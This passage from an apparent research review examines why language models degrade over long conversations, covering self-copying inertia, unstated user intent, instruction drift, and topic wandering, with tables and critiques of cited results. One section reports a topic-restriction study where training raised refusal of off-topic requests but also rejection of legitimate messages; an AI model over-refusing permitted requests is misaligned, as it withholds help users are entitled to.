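Here *c* is the recent part of the history, π₀ and π are the model's probabilities before and during training, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as *a*ₛ gains probability relative to *a*ₗ. The method assumes that a shorter history produces less copying, so nobody has to judge which action was better.

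The table gives average scores over eight environments, which include mazes, games, household tasks and a shopping site.

| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Clip Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 59.0 | 67.4 | 72.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 47.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

Clip Context beat the full history for every model, but by much less for GPT-4o-mini than for the two smaller models. Training added 2.5 to 4.6 points for Qwen3-8B but made almost no difference for Llama-3.1-8B. It also reduced diagonal attention in Qwen3-8B by about 11%.

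Wan and colleagues do not claim to have proved that diagonal attention causes the failures. Li and colleagues give a reason for caution, since attention to a reply in Qwen3-14B did not indicate whether replacing it helped or changed nothing. But they did not measure the diagonal pattern specifically, so both findings can be right. The environments also differ from conversations with a user. An agent in a maze produces many short, similar replies, which probably makes copying more likely. Inertia is therefore a good explanation of why agents get stuck in loops, but there is less evidence that it explains failures on sharded tasks.

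### The intent that the user leaves unstated

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models can solve these tasks but misread what the user wants. When details are missing, a model trained to be helpful reasonably assumes what a typical user would mean and gives a provisional answer. The user then adds another detail without objecting to the answer, and the model takes this as approval of its assumption. In the snowball problem, for example, the late remark about melting should overturn the answer of 3 hours, but a model may treat the remark as an addition to an answer the user has accepted.

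Liu and colleagues express the argument as a formula:

P(*R* | *C*) = Σ P(*R* | *I*) · P(*I* | *C*)

*C* is the conversation so far, *R* is a reply, and the sum runs over every intent *I* the user might have. The first factor is the ability to carry out a known intent, and the second is the ability to infer the intent from the conversation. Suppose a model understands 60% of its tasks and solves 90% of those. If it never solves a misunderstood task by luck, it succeeds on 54% of all tasks.

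They conclude that larger models and better training alone cannot close the gap, because the conversation itself lacks the necessary information. This is convincing for the early turns of a sharded task but not for the last one. By then, the simulated user has revealed every detail, and models given the same details in one list do almost as well as with the original instruction. The small losses of GPT-5.6-Luna on coding tasks are also evidence against a fixed limit.

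The formula also assumes that, once the intent is known, the rest of the conversation has no effect on the reply. Earlier replies are part of *C*, so under the formula they can do harm only by making the intent harder to infer. It does not account for a model that understands the request and still copies an earlier mistake, as in an example from Huang and colleagues. A user asked GPT-5.2 to switch to a different method of plotting data, and the model did so but kept a setting from its earlier program that does not work with the new method.

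Liu and colleagues' remedy is a mediator, a language model placed between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the conversation and writes one complete request in the user's voice, and the assistant answers only that request. Another component, the refiner, derives rules for the mediator by comparing failed conversations with the complete instructions for the same tasks, and it needs only five examples per task. The researchers tested the system on the four pass-or-fail tasks, with the pieces in a logical order.

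| Average score | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction | 86.9 | 91.1 | 94.7 |
| Pieces over several turns | 53.6 | 48.5 | 60.8 |
| The same, with the mediator | 73.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 |

(The 91.1 is the average of GPT-5.2's four task scores. Liu and colleagues give 92.7, which does not match them.)

The mediator recovered about 60% of the loss for each model. Two other remedies helped GPT-4o-mini much less. It scored 54.7 with summaries of the conversation and 56.5 with Mem0, a system that stores facts and retrieves them later. Liu and colleagues infer that the problem is understanding rather than memory. However, their mediator both spells out the user's intent and hides the earlier replies from the assistant. One of its learned rules is to collect details only from the user and ignore the AI's responses. The gain therefore fits equally well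 with the view that models are misled by their own text.

### Resetting or sorting the history

Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, describe a system that makes the same two changes, but only when the model seems to have lost its way. It measures the model's uncertainty about each token by the entropy

*H* = −Σ P(*v*) log P(*v*)

where P(*v*) is the probability of token *v* and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. ERGO averages it over each reply. If the average rises by more than a set threshold from one reply to the next, the model rewrites all the user's messages as a single instruction, a fresh copy of the model answers it, and the conversation continues from there.

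GPT-4o averaged 75.6 on five sharded tasks with ERGO, 51.4 without it, and 79.2 with whole instructions. ERGO's resets cannot explain all of this 24-point gain. GPT-4o triggered one reset for every 51 pieces and a task has about six pieces, so at most 12% of its conversations included a reset. Even if each reset had raised a score from 0 to 100, the average would have risen by only 12 points. Khalid and colleagues took the scores without ERGO from the 2025 experiment instead of rerunning it, so differences in the questions or the set-up may account for much of the rest.

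A test on Llama-3.1-8B avoids part of this problem by comparing ERGO with other ways of timing the resets. On database tasks, ERGO gained 40.0 points and a fixed schedule of one reset every five pieces gained 26.1, but ERGO reset 96 times and the fixed schedule 44. On action tasks, ERGO gained 12.5 points and the fixed schedule 8.5, and ERGO used fewer resets. With only 50 questions per task, a difference of 4 points could easily be chance. Resetting probably helps this model, but the benefit of timing the resets by entropy remains uncertain.

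*Context-Agent* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the conversation history by topic. It stores each topic as a tree in which every exchange is a node. If the user goes back to an earlier point and tries an alternative, such as a second version of a travel plan, the system starts a new branch there. A small language model classifies each new message as continuing the current topic, returning to an old one or opening another. The main model then receives the current branch in full and short summaries of everything else.

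Hu and colleagues tested Context-Agent on 405 conversations they built to change topic often, most of them 10 to 25 rounds long. GPT-4.1 met 88.9% of the requirements with Context-Agent's tree, 86.0% with the full history and 55.2% with only the last four turns. For Llama 3.1-70B, the figures were 71.4%, 65.1% and 44.0%. The tree also roughly halved the text the models had to read. These results suggest that off-topic text distracts models, whoever wrote it. They do not help decide between the other explanations, because the current branch still contains the model's replies and the user's scattered details.

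### What gets lost

Each of these remedies can discard something that the conversation still needs. ERGO rewrites only the user's messages, so if the model offers three hotels and the user chooses "the second one", a reset removes the list that shows which hotel the user meant. The mediator can lose the same information if it follows its rule about ignoring the AI's responses. Rewriting can also fail when the input is long. With ERGO, Llama-3.1-8B's score for captioning tables fell from 13.3 to 12.3, and Khalid and colleagues report that the model struggled to rewrite whole tables.

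Clip Context drops early facts along with early mistakes. In the household tasks, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 with the full history but 54.5 with Clip Context. Summaries can preserve such facts, but they can also introduce errors. Wan and colleagues tested this on difficult web research with agents that summarized their history at each cut. Agents that kept only the summaries answered before running out of steps in 63.7% of cases, and 37.4% of those answers were correct. Agents that also kept the last six rounds did so in 30.8% of cases, and 63.3% of those answers were correct.

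Context-Agent keeps a passing remark on another topic only if the summary includes it, so a model could still recommend lilies, which are toxic to cats, to the user who mentioned cat hair on the couch.

Selective deletion would avoid some of these losses, but it is hard to tell in advance which replies matter. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide at each turn whether GPT-5.2 should read its earlier replies. The classifier preserved more than 99% of the performance with the full history but saved only 13% of the tokens. It only weakly predicted whether the judge would prefer the response written with or without the earlier replies.

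### Which explanations can hold together?

The explanations are compatible if the user's omission causes the first error and the model's own reply makes it persist. In that case, the model guesses the missing detail, and the guess stays in the history. When the user supplies the real detail, the model adds it to the old answer instead of starting again. Inertia is one possible reason it does so. This sequence also fits two of the behaviours found in the 2025 experiment, answering too early and building on earlier attempts.

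The explanations compete over how much of the loss each causes. If the earlier replies do most of the harm, deleting them should be enough. If the scattered details do most of it, restating them should be enough, even with the old replies still in place. The 2025 experiment covers three of the four possible combinations. These are GPT-4o's scores on the pass-or-fail tasks:

| | Model's replies in the history | No earlier replies |
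|---|---|---|
| User's details spread over several turns | 59.1 | not tested |
| User's details gathered in the last message | 76.6 | 90.9 |

Gathering the details added 17.5 points, and removing the earlier conversation added another 14.3. Both causes therefore seem to matter for this model, and neither remedy is enough alone. The experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to the missing test, which would delete the replies without gathering the details. Its small average gain suggests that deleting the replies achieves little alone. But they averaged over other models and tasks and scored only the final reply, so their result cannot simply replace the missing one.

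A better experiment would run all four combinations with the same models, tasks and scoring. Researchers could do part of this with the mediator by sending its rewritten request to the assistant once by itself and once at the end of the unedited conversation. If the request worked equally well in both places, the scattered details would be the main problem. If it worked much better by itself, the earlier conversation would itself be making the assistant perform worse.

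To test inertia separately, researchers could reword and reorder the earlier replies without changing their claims. This should reduce copying by position, but a false assumption should mislead the model as much as before. Some of these tests also need users who can respond freely, because a replayed conversation cannot show how often a user would notice and correct a wrong guess.

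## Why do standing instructions lose force as a conversation goes on?

A company may tell its assistant at the start of a conversation to answer in French, keep replies short or never promise a refund. Models often follow such an instruction in their early replies and less often later, even though the full instruction is still in the conversation history. Researchers call this instruction drift, or persona drift when the instruction assigns a character.

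### Two chatbots in conversation

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same model talk to each other for eight exchanges, each made up of a user message and a reply. One copy played the user and the other the assistant, each with its own system prompt. For example, the assistant might be instructed to "Always reply in French" and the user to be constantly joyful.

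To score an exchange, the researchers replaced the user's message with a probe question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and had the assistant answer that instead. A short program then scored the answer from 0 to 1. For the French rule, the score was a language detector's confidence that the answer was in French. The probe and its answer never entered the conversation, so they could not reinforce the instruction.

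In 200 conversations between two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, each copy followed its own instruction less as the conversation went on. Each also began to follow the other's instruction, which it had never seen but picked up from the other's messages. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score still fell by 10%. Both models are now several generations old.

### Attention to the system prompt

Li and colleagues suspected that the model's attention to the system prompt was declining. They measured the share of total attention weight that fell on the prompt's tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, this share stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies, whereas evenly spread attention would make it shrink slightly with every new token. They call this drop attention decay. In their simplified mathematical account, the model's own text stays close to the system prompt in its internal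 representation, while the user's messages bring in unrelated material that competes for attention.

Their remedy, split-softmax, raises the prompt's share from π to πᵏ, where *k* lies between 0 and 1 and smaller values have a stronger effect. If αᵢ is the attention weight on token *i*, the new weight is

α′ᵢ = αᵢ · πᵏ / π, for tokens in the system prompt

α′ᵢ = αᵢ · (1 − πᵏ) / (1 − π), for all other tokens

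If the system prompt receives 4% of the attention and *k* is 0.5, its share rises to 20%. Each of its tokens then counts five times as much as before, and every other token loses a sixth of its weight, so the weights still add up to 1.

Stronger settings made the model follow its instruction better but lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The researchers therefore compared the remedies at settings that lowered accuracy by about the same amount. Split-softmax worked better early in the conversation, and repeating the system prompt before user messages worked better later. A third method, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. It did very well in the first exchange but poorly in long conversations.

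This is limited evidence that falling attention causes drift. The two occurred together, but the published plot of the decline covers only one attention head, in a smaller model than the one that drifted. Split-softmax might reduce drift even if the drift had another cause, because more attention to an instruction could compensate for many problems.

### Remembering a rule and breaking it

Models that break a rule can usually still state it. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), models developed ideas under a constraint, and their recall of it stayed at the maximum throughout five exchanges. When the prompts put pressure on the constraint, Gemini Flash-Lite fell short of the adherence standard in 42.1% of runs after the first exchange and 86.8% after the fifth, while GPT-5.4's failure rate never exceeded 21.1%. Simple forgetting doesn't explain these failures, but a model could pay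 enough attention to a rule to recite it when asked and still too little to apply it unprompted.

The model's own earlier replies also affect whether it follows an instruction. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, gave four older Gemma and Llama models written conversation histories of up to 50 exchanges, edited so that the replies either all followed a rule or all broke it. Whether the earlier replies followed the rule affected the next reply more than whether the rule appeared once, in every user message or not at all. The two smaller models followed a rule they had never been given if the earlier replies followed it. This resembles conversational inertia, in which a model copies its own earlier text.

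Copying could explain why one violation leads to more, but it cannot explain the first, because every reply before it obeyed the rule. To test recovery, Robinette and colleagues placed a single violation five exchanges before the end of a history in which every other reply obeyed the rule. They tried several responses to that violation and to any that followed. The table shows how often the final reply obeyed the rule.

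| Response to each violation | Gemma 7B, 10 exchanges | Gemma 7B, 50 exchanges | Gemma 2 27B, 10 exchanges | Gemma 2 27B, 50 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 57.5% | 73.9% | 31.8% |
| Repeat the rule | 64.6% | 61.1% | 78.9% | 76.4% |
| Explain the error, show a corrected reply and repeat the rule | 53.6% | 52.5% | 77.1% | 72.1% |
| Process the rule through a separate attention calculation | 41.1% | 38.9% | 83.6% | 81.2% |

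When nothing was done about violations, Gemma 2 27B did much worse in the longer conversations, even though these had 44 good examples before the bad one and the shorter ones had only four. If copying were the only cause, the model should have done better in the longer conversations, so length itself does some harm. The results of the last remedy support the attention account for this model. The same remedy made Gemma 7B do worse, mainly because the model often evaded the question.

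### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, dispute the idea that drift keeps growing. At each turn, they measured the KL divergence between a model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, their reference for behaviour consistent with the goal. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In one task, small Llama and Qwen models and Llama-3.1-70B played customers with a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. In another, models repeatedly rewrote a passage under fixed rules while the user made conflicting requests, such as adding a personal anecdote.

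Divergence went up and down but did not keep rising. The researchers describe it with the equation

*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*(*D*ₜ) + *η*ₜ − *δ*ₜ

where *D*ₜ is the divergence at turn *t*, *g* is the model's systematic tendency, *η*ₜ is random variation and *δ*ₜ is the effect of a reminder. If *g* lowers large divergences and raises small ones, *D* settles around a stable level. To estimate this level, they fitted the change from one turn to the next as *a* + *bD*ₜ, which is zero when *D*ₜ = −*a*/*b*. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them. For Llama-3.1-70B, it rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, contrary to the researchers' claim of a consistent fall.

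The fit is weak evidence that anything pulls the model back. Without reminders, Llama-3.1-70B's slope *b* was −1.05. Random variation around a fixed average would give a slope of −1, because the next divergence would not depend on the current one. With reminders, Llama-3.1-8B's slope was −2.44, and a process with that slope would overshoot further at every turn instead of settling. The rewriting task lasted only eight turns, which gives seven changes to fit. The safer conclusion is that divergence showed no clear upward trend in short conversations.

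The decline continued in longer tests. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 14 exchanges, and after every second exchange, four models rated the latest messages on a symptom scale from 0 to 54. Without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. About 8 of those 20 points were lost between the first and second ratings, so the drift slowed but had not stopped by the end. Some of the decline may be natural, since a student who has already described losing their homework has little reason to mention it again.

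Leins and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Dongre and colleagues because a shop's agent keeps asking about the order, which reminds the simulated customer of its goal, whereas the friend never mentions the student's persona. They did not test this explanation.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) tested 11 models in 50-exchange conversations, with constraints taken from real chats, such as using no pronouns. With one constraint, accuracy fell by 26% on average between the first reply and the last. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost no more than 12%. Some models may have lost accuracy partly because the test program dropped the earliest text when a conversation exceeded their input limit. But accuracy also fell by 27% in a mixed condition where every active constraint had appeared within the previous 15 exchanges.

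Newer models differ widely in how well they keep to what a conversation has established. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) tested three of them on 40 scenarios and measured the share in which each model still did so. Between turns 20 and 50, that share fell from 100% to 95% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, from 92.5% to 82.5% for GPT-5.4, and from 47.5% to 32.5% for Gemini-3.1-Pro. These are losses of only two, four and six scenarios, so the gaps between the models are more certain than the rates of decline.

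The evidence for levelling off comes from the shortest tests. In *Models Recall What They Violate*, 88% of Gemini Flash-Lite's decline under pressure came at the second exchange, and its performance then held steady up to the fifth. If drift is often fast at first and slow afterwards, a short test can show a plateau where a longer one would show a continuing decline. This might explain why the findings conflict, but the tests also used different models and measures.

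*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) goes further and argues that corrections can only slow drift, never reverse it, because the uncorrected text stays in the history and continues to influence the model. Results from Canaverde and colleagues count against the strict form of this claim. When they replaced the old constraint with a new one, even after 40 exchanges, average accuracy returned to about its initial level. But it then fell faster than it had at the start, so the older text may still have had some influence.

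### Steering every token

If an instruction loses force because it is far back in the text, a program could apply it outside the text. *DIAL* (2026) does this with an adapter, a small trained network that edits the model's internal activations at every token. The adapter reads the instruction once and stores the result. At each token, it uses the stored instruction and the current and recent activations to compute a direction *u* and a threshold τ, which depends on how strongly the designer wants the instruction to apply. It then replaces the activations *h* with

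*h*′ = *h* + max(0, τ − *u* · *h*) *u*

The term *u* · *h* measures how far the activations already point in the chosen direction. The adapter changes them only if they fall short of the threshold, in which case it adds the missing amount and rescales the result. It learned these edits by imitating classifier-free guidance on single replies.

The multi-turn test used 100 concepts that the adapter had not seen in training. Each conversation had ten requests, and the model had to work the concept into every answer. For example, if the concept was superhero stories, an answer about becoming an author might mention Batman. Two language models scored how well each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. The comparison included DIAL-LoRA, a version of the model that was trained in the same way and reads the concept from a line of text at the start of its reply.

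| Method | Given once: turn 1 | Given once: turn 2 | Given once: turn 10 | Restated every turn: turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 1.27 |
| DIAL | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 1.62 (with prompting) |
| DIAL-LoRA | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 1.35 |

(The paper counts a request and its answer as one turn.)

When the model received the concept only once, prompting had almost no effect by turn 10, with a score close to the 0.16 of a model given no instruction. DIAL kept more of the concept but still weakened, scoring 0.65 lower over turns 2 to 10 than on the same requests asked separately. Much of this drop probably comes from its training on single replies. When the researchers added unrelated earlier turns to half of the training examples, a combined score for concept, relevance and fluency stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout, whereas the original adapter's score fell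 to 0.75 by turn 10.

The sharp drop at turn 2 for prompting may overstate drift, because the prompt was part of the first user message and a model could reasonably take it to apply only to that request. A system prompt would have been a fairer test of a standing instruction.

Restating the concept in every user message gave a score of 1.27 at turn 10, well above DIAL's 0.69 when it received the concept once. Adding DIAL to the restated prompt gave the highest score at every turn. But DIAL needs access to the model's activations, which companies using a closed model usually don't have.

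### The cost and limits of repetition

Repeating a short instruction adds few tokens each time, but the total grows if the copies stay in the history, because the model reads all earlier copies again before each reply. If a program adds a 30-token rule to each of 50 user messages, the model processes 30 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 38,250 extra tokens in total. Repeating a 1,000-token system prompt in the same way adds 1.275 million. Leins and colleagues avoided this build-up by inserting each reminder for one reply and then removing it. Used before all 50 replies, that method would add 1,500 tokens for the short rule and 50,000 for the long prompt.

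Reminding a model of its persona has an effect that fades quickly. When Leins and colleagues inserted the full persona description three times, the symptom score rose by an average of 0.82 points across intervals with a reminder and fell by an average of 5.19 across intervals without one, though the intervals without a reminder include the steep early decline. Overall, repeating the description slowed the drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed it by 22% to 27%. The short reminder had no statistically significant effect for the milder version of the persona. Giving reminders only when a monitor detected drift worked no better overall than giving them on a fixed schedule.

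Repetition can also fail when the instruction is a prohibition. In the ten-exchange recovery test, repeating the rule raised Gemma 7B's compliance with style rules from 48.5% to 70.0%, but its compliance with security and alignment rules barely changed, going from 60.7% to 60.0%. Many of the security and alignment rules forbid particular words, so each reminder repeats the forbidden word. When the reminder also explained the error and showed a corrected reply, compliance with security and alignment rules fell to 44.0%.

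A model may fail to follow a rule even when the rule is in every input. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a program that keeps a standing instruction in each input. In its example, every reply had to begin with the letter "r". With the program, the model broke this rule at turn 4 but followed it again at turn 10. It broke the rule at both turns when the program wasn't used. The example is a single conversation, so it shows only that such failures occur.

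Several rules are harder to maintain than one. In the 50-exchange tests by Canaverde and colleagues, accuracy fell by 38% when three constraints applied from the start and by 63% when the user added them one at a time. The second drop is larger partly because those conversations began with only one constraint, which was easier to follow.

A more specific reminder may work better than a full repetition. Leins and colleagues also had a language model compare the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and write a short correction, for instance to show more of a symptom that had faded. This slowed the drift by 87%. However, the correcting model was given ratings on the same 18 symptoms that the researchers used to measure success, so it could target exactly what was being measured. The gain may be smaller for behaviour that those ratings do not cover.

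## Why do models wander between topics or stay too long on one?

A standing instruction applies to every reply, but a model must also judge timing, such as when a topic is finished. Models get this wrong in two ways. Over-exploration is opening new topics or questions before the current one is finished, and over-focusing is staying on one topic, detail or request after the conversation should have moved on.

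Suppose a hospital uses a model to interview a nurse about new scheduling software. The model can ask ten questions to learn how the hospital trained its staff, what goes wrong with the software and whether the nurse would keep it. The nurse mentions turning up twice for shifts that the software had cancelled. The model then asks about pay and computers in medicine without asking how that happened, which is over-exploration. When it returns to the cancelled shifts, the nurse explains that the software sends no alerts. Although this answers the question, the model goes on to ask what the screen looked like, what time it was and how the nurse felt on the way home. This is over-focusing, and the model runs out of questions before asking whether the nurse would keep the software.

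"Wandering" and "staying too long" are descriptions, not established measures. The closest published wording is in *NewsInterview* (Spangher, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which reports that models tend to "rabbit-hole" instead of changing topic.

The terms also differ from exploration and exploitation in reinforcement learning, where exploring means trying actions of uncertain value to find out how well they work, and exploiting means choosing the action that has worked best so far. A model that has learned to change the subject constantly because doing so earned a reward is exploiting in that sense while over-exploring the conversation. *T²PO*, a method for training agents over many turns, uses "exploration" in the reinforcement-learning sense when it attributes unstable training to actions that yield little information, which can be digressions or repeated questions.

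### Following a user off the subject

Sometimes the user changes the subject, and the model must either follow or stay on topic. *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,080 artificial dialogues from nine fields, such as health, travel and banking. Each dialogue came with instructions about what the assistant may discuss. The researchers inserted distractors, user messages that lead away from the task. For example, after booking a flight, the user might ask how to get a pilot's licence. The assistant was supposed to decline with a fixed sentence.

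They then trained a model with 43 billion parameters on the dialogues and tested it on banking, which they had left out of the training. Two experts also wrote 100 distractors for 20 of the banking dialogues. These distractors were harder because they stayed closer to the task.

| Model | Artificial distractors declined | Human-written distractors declined | On-topic messages answered (human-written set) |
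|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 74.0% | 52.5% | 99.7% |
| 43B model before this training | 22.9% | 10.1% | 99.1% |
| Trained on dialogues by GPT-4-Turbo | 99.2% | 74.7% | 99.5% |
| Trained on dialogues by Mixtral | 99.8% | 94.9% | 96.7% |

Training made a large difference, but the version that declined the most human-written distractors also rejected the most legitimate messages. The scores may understate how well the untrained models stayed on topic, because a program scored the replies by looking for phrases such as "I am sorry". A model that steered the user back in other words could be counted as having followed the distraction.

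Models were also easier to distract later in a conversation. In a test on 20 dialogues, the untrained 43B model followed 22% of distractors placed at the first turn and 86% of those at the ninth. GPT-4-Turbo's rate rose only from 14% to 19%, and the trained model's never exceeded 2%. All these models are now old. The training taught only whether to follow the user off a permitted topic. An interviewer has to choose among several permitted topics, and learning to refuse doesn't help with that choice.

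### Carrying the old topic into the new one

When a user has good reason to change the subject, the model should drop what no longer matters. Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Continuity*, published in May, by joining the openings of two unrelated conversations. One set of conversations consisted of questions about Wikipedia topics, and the other of friendly chats between people with assigned personas. At each user message, the model had to write an answer, say whether the message continued the topic or switched to a new one, and list the earlier messages that were relevant. At a switch, the correct list is empty. The researchers define the over-carry rate as

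OC = (number of switches at which the model lists any earlier message) / (number of switches)

They also give an F1 score for recognizing switches, which is high only if a model catches most switches and raises few false alarms. The table shows six of the ten models.

| Model | Wikipedia: F1 | Wikipedia: over-carry | Personas: F1 | Personas: over-carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.973 | 0.3% | 0.763 | 30.9% |
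| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.941 | 0.6% | 0.703 | 10.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.695 | 0.2% | 0.618 | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.612 | 44.6% | 0.812 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.622 | 88.2% | 0.548 | 94.5% |
| Phi-4 | 0.367 | 0.2% | 0.486 | 24.8% |

Recognizing a topic switch and acting on it are separate abilities. GPT-4o-mini had the best F1 score on the persona chats, yet it listed old messages as relevant at every switch (over-carry). An explicit cue such as "switching gears" cut over-carry on these chats from 30.9% to 17.6% for o3, but only from 100% to 97% for GPT-4o-mini.

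On the Wikipedia set, the models' scores mostly reflect wrongly flagged topic switches, although Sinha and colleagues say that models often miss switches. The set has 625 switches among 5,700 user messages, so GPT-4o's F1 scores of 0.695 for switches and 0.943 for continuations imply that it caught nearly every switch and wrongly flagged about a tenth of all messages. By the same calculation, Phi-4 wrongly flagged more than a third. Missed switches were a bigger problem in the persona chats, where Llama-3.1-8B overlooked about half.

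False alarms also make it harder to interpret the finding that models recognize switches less well when they come later. A later switch has more ordinary messages before it, and the model may flag any of them by mistake, so F1 can fall even if the model is just as likely to notice the switch.

The study is better evidence about what models consider relevant than about what they write, because the researchers did not check whether the answers used the old material. They also did not check whether models kept enough of it when the topic continued, so a model that always returned an empty list would have a perfect over-carry rate. The joins between topics are more abrupt than most real changes of subject, and remembering what someone said earlier can be sensible in a friendly chat.

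### Interviews need both depth and coverage

An interviewer has to pursue an answer far enough to understand it and still reach the other topics, so an interview can reveal whether a model wanders or stays too long on one topic. Spangher and colleagues collected more than 40,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. They showed Llama-3.1-70B each interview up to a certain point, had it write the next question, and compared that question's purpose with the purpose of the question the journalist asked.

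The model asked more follow-up questions than the journalists and returned less often to the main points of the interview. As interviews went on, it also asked more questions about opinions and broader trends, some of them vague, while the journalists did not. It therefore tended both to stay on the last answer and to drift into generalities. It almost never acknowledged what the source had said, whereas about 9% of the journalists' utterances did.

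The model asked more questions about the main points when it was given an outline of the interview's goals or reasoned first about what remained to ask, but it still asked fewer than the journalists did. Other questions can be as good as the ones the journalists chose, though. A former professional journalist who took the same test asked questions with the same purpose as the original in 54.5% of cases, compared with 36.2% for the model. The model also continued a human's interview each time, so the test could not show how the model's own digressions build up.

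In a second experiment, models conducted whole interviews with a simulated source and had to extract as many facts as possible. Four models obtained 42% to 50% of the facts, and 75% to 85% when the source stopped withholding relevant facts. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the source withholding facts, and poor choice of topic can explain only part of it.

A chatbot can ask many follow-up questions without getting deep answers. In *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (Cuevas, Scurrell et al., 2025), three chatbots interviewed 399 people about how AI systems should behave. Two of the chatbots used language models and could tailor follow-up questions to each answer. The answers were relevant and clear but rarely included specific motives or personal examples.

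### Learning one fact during a chat about something else

The right moment to change the subject also depends on what the other person wants to talk about. Sato, Baba and colleagues (2025) study this in *Proactive User Information Acquisition via Chats on User-Favored Topics*. A model chats with a person about a topic they like, such as fishing, and has eight messages to find out an unrelated fact, such as whether they are particular about audio equipment. One good way is to ask whether they listen to music while waiting for a bite, then whether they take their expensive earphones. The chat succeeds only if the model learns the fact and human judges find none of its messages abrupt.

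| Share of chats, by who leads | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the fact | 82% | 92% | 84% | 88% |
| No abrupt message | 22% | 6% | 8% | 20% |
| Both | 12% | 2% | 0% | 12% |

The models usually got the information, but clumsily. *Prompting and Evaluating Large Language Models for Proactive Dialogues* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found the same tendency in ChatGPT, which reached a target topic but forced the transition. The standard is strict, since a chat fails if even one message in eight is abrupt, and people did no better than GPT-4o.

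Sato and colleagues examined the first abrupt message in each of 60 failed chats led by models. In 30 of them, the model either raised the question without context or invented an unnatural link to the topic. In 21, it found a natural link but then focused too much on the question. In the other 9, it kept asking after it had the answer. The last two groups, which make up half of the sample, are cases of over-focusing.

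### Which causes have researchers tested?

One likely cause is training that rewards a single good reply, though for topic choice this explanation is still conjecture. A follow-up question usually looks relevant when a judge sees it next to the last answer, and its drawback appears only later, when there is no time left for another topic. *ICPO* (2026) found that a common form of reinforcement learning, which rewards only a correct final answer, impaired multi-turn conversation on maths tasks, but that experiment concerns answering too soon, not choosing topics. Sreedhar and colleagues showed that different training data can change how models handle distractions, which does not prove that the original training caused the problem. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models carry old material forward because their training favours continuity, but they did not test this.

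Another possible cause is that the model keeps no explicit record of what the conversation has covered, so it has to work this out again from the history before each reply. Sato and colleagues found that GPT-4o could do this when asked directly. It matched human judges in 88% of cases on whether a chat had revealed the fact and what the answer was. Some models still kept asking after they had the answer, so they probably didn't make this check, or didn't use the result, when writing a reply.

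Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026) built *SparkMe*, an interviewer that keeps an explicit record of what has been covered. After each answer, one component updates notes on 48 subtopics and marks those that are complete. Another asks the next question, and a third simulates possible continuations to find promising topics that are not in the interview guide. With 200 simulated interviewees, *SparkMe* reached average coverage of 0.977 out of 1 within 38 turns.

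A record alone is not enough. StorySage also takes notes but reached only 0.643, while Interview-GPT reached 0.930 without an explicit record, with a limit of 72 turns. A record may therefore help most with efficiency, by preventing unnecessary questions. But the systems differ in many other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the record's effect.

A third possible cause is the lack of a stopping rule. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) argues that systems based on language models have no explicit way to weigh asking another question against acting on what they know. It proposes estimating how much each possible question would reduce uncertainty about what the user wants. *SparkMe* uses a simpler rule and ends the interview when no subtopic is left. Three of the four systems that Anugraha and colleagues compared it with had no specific stopping rule, so the researchers imposed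 the limit of 72 turns. A system without such a rule can clearly go on too long, but this evidence does not show how much adding one would help.

Conversational inertia may also contribute, because a model that copies its earlier replies could keep asking the same kind of follow-up question. Wan and colleagues studied this inertia mainly in agents in games and other simulated environments, so its role in interviews is conjecture too.

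### Why "explore more" tends to trade one error for the other

A designer who sees a model stuck on one topic might add "explore more" to its prompt. The trouble is that this makes the model more willing to move on whether or not the topic is finished. Suppose each topic needs exactly three questions, and after every answer the model moves on with probability *p*, without regard to what it has learned. The chances are:

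- leaving too early: 1 − (1 − *p*)²
- leaving at the right time: *p*(1 − *p*)²
- staying too long: (1 − *p*)³

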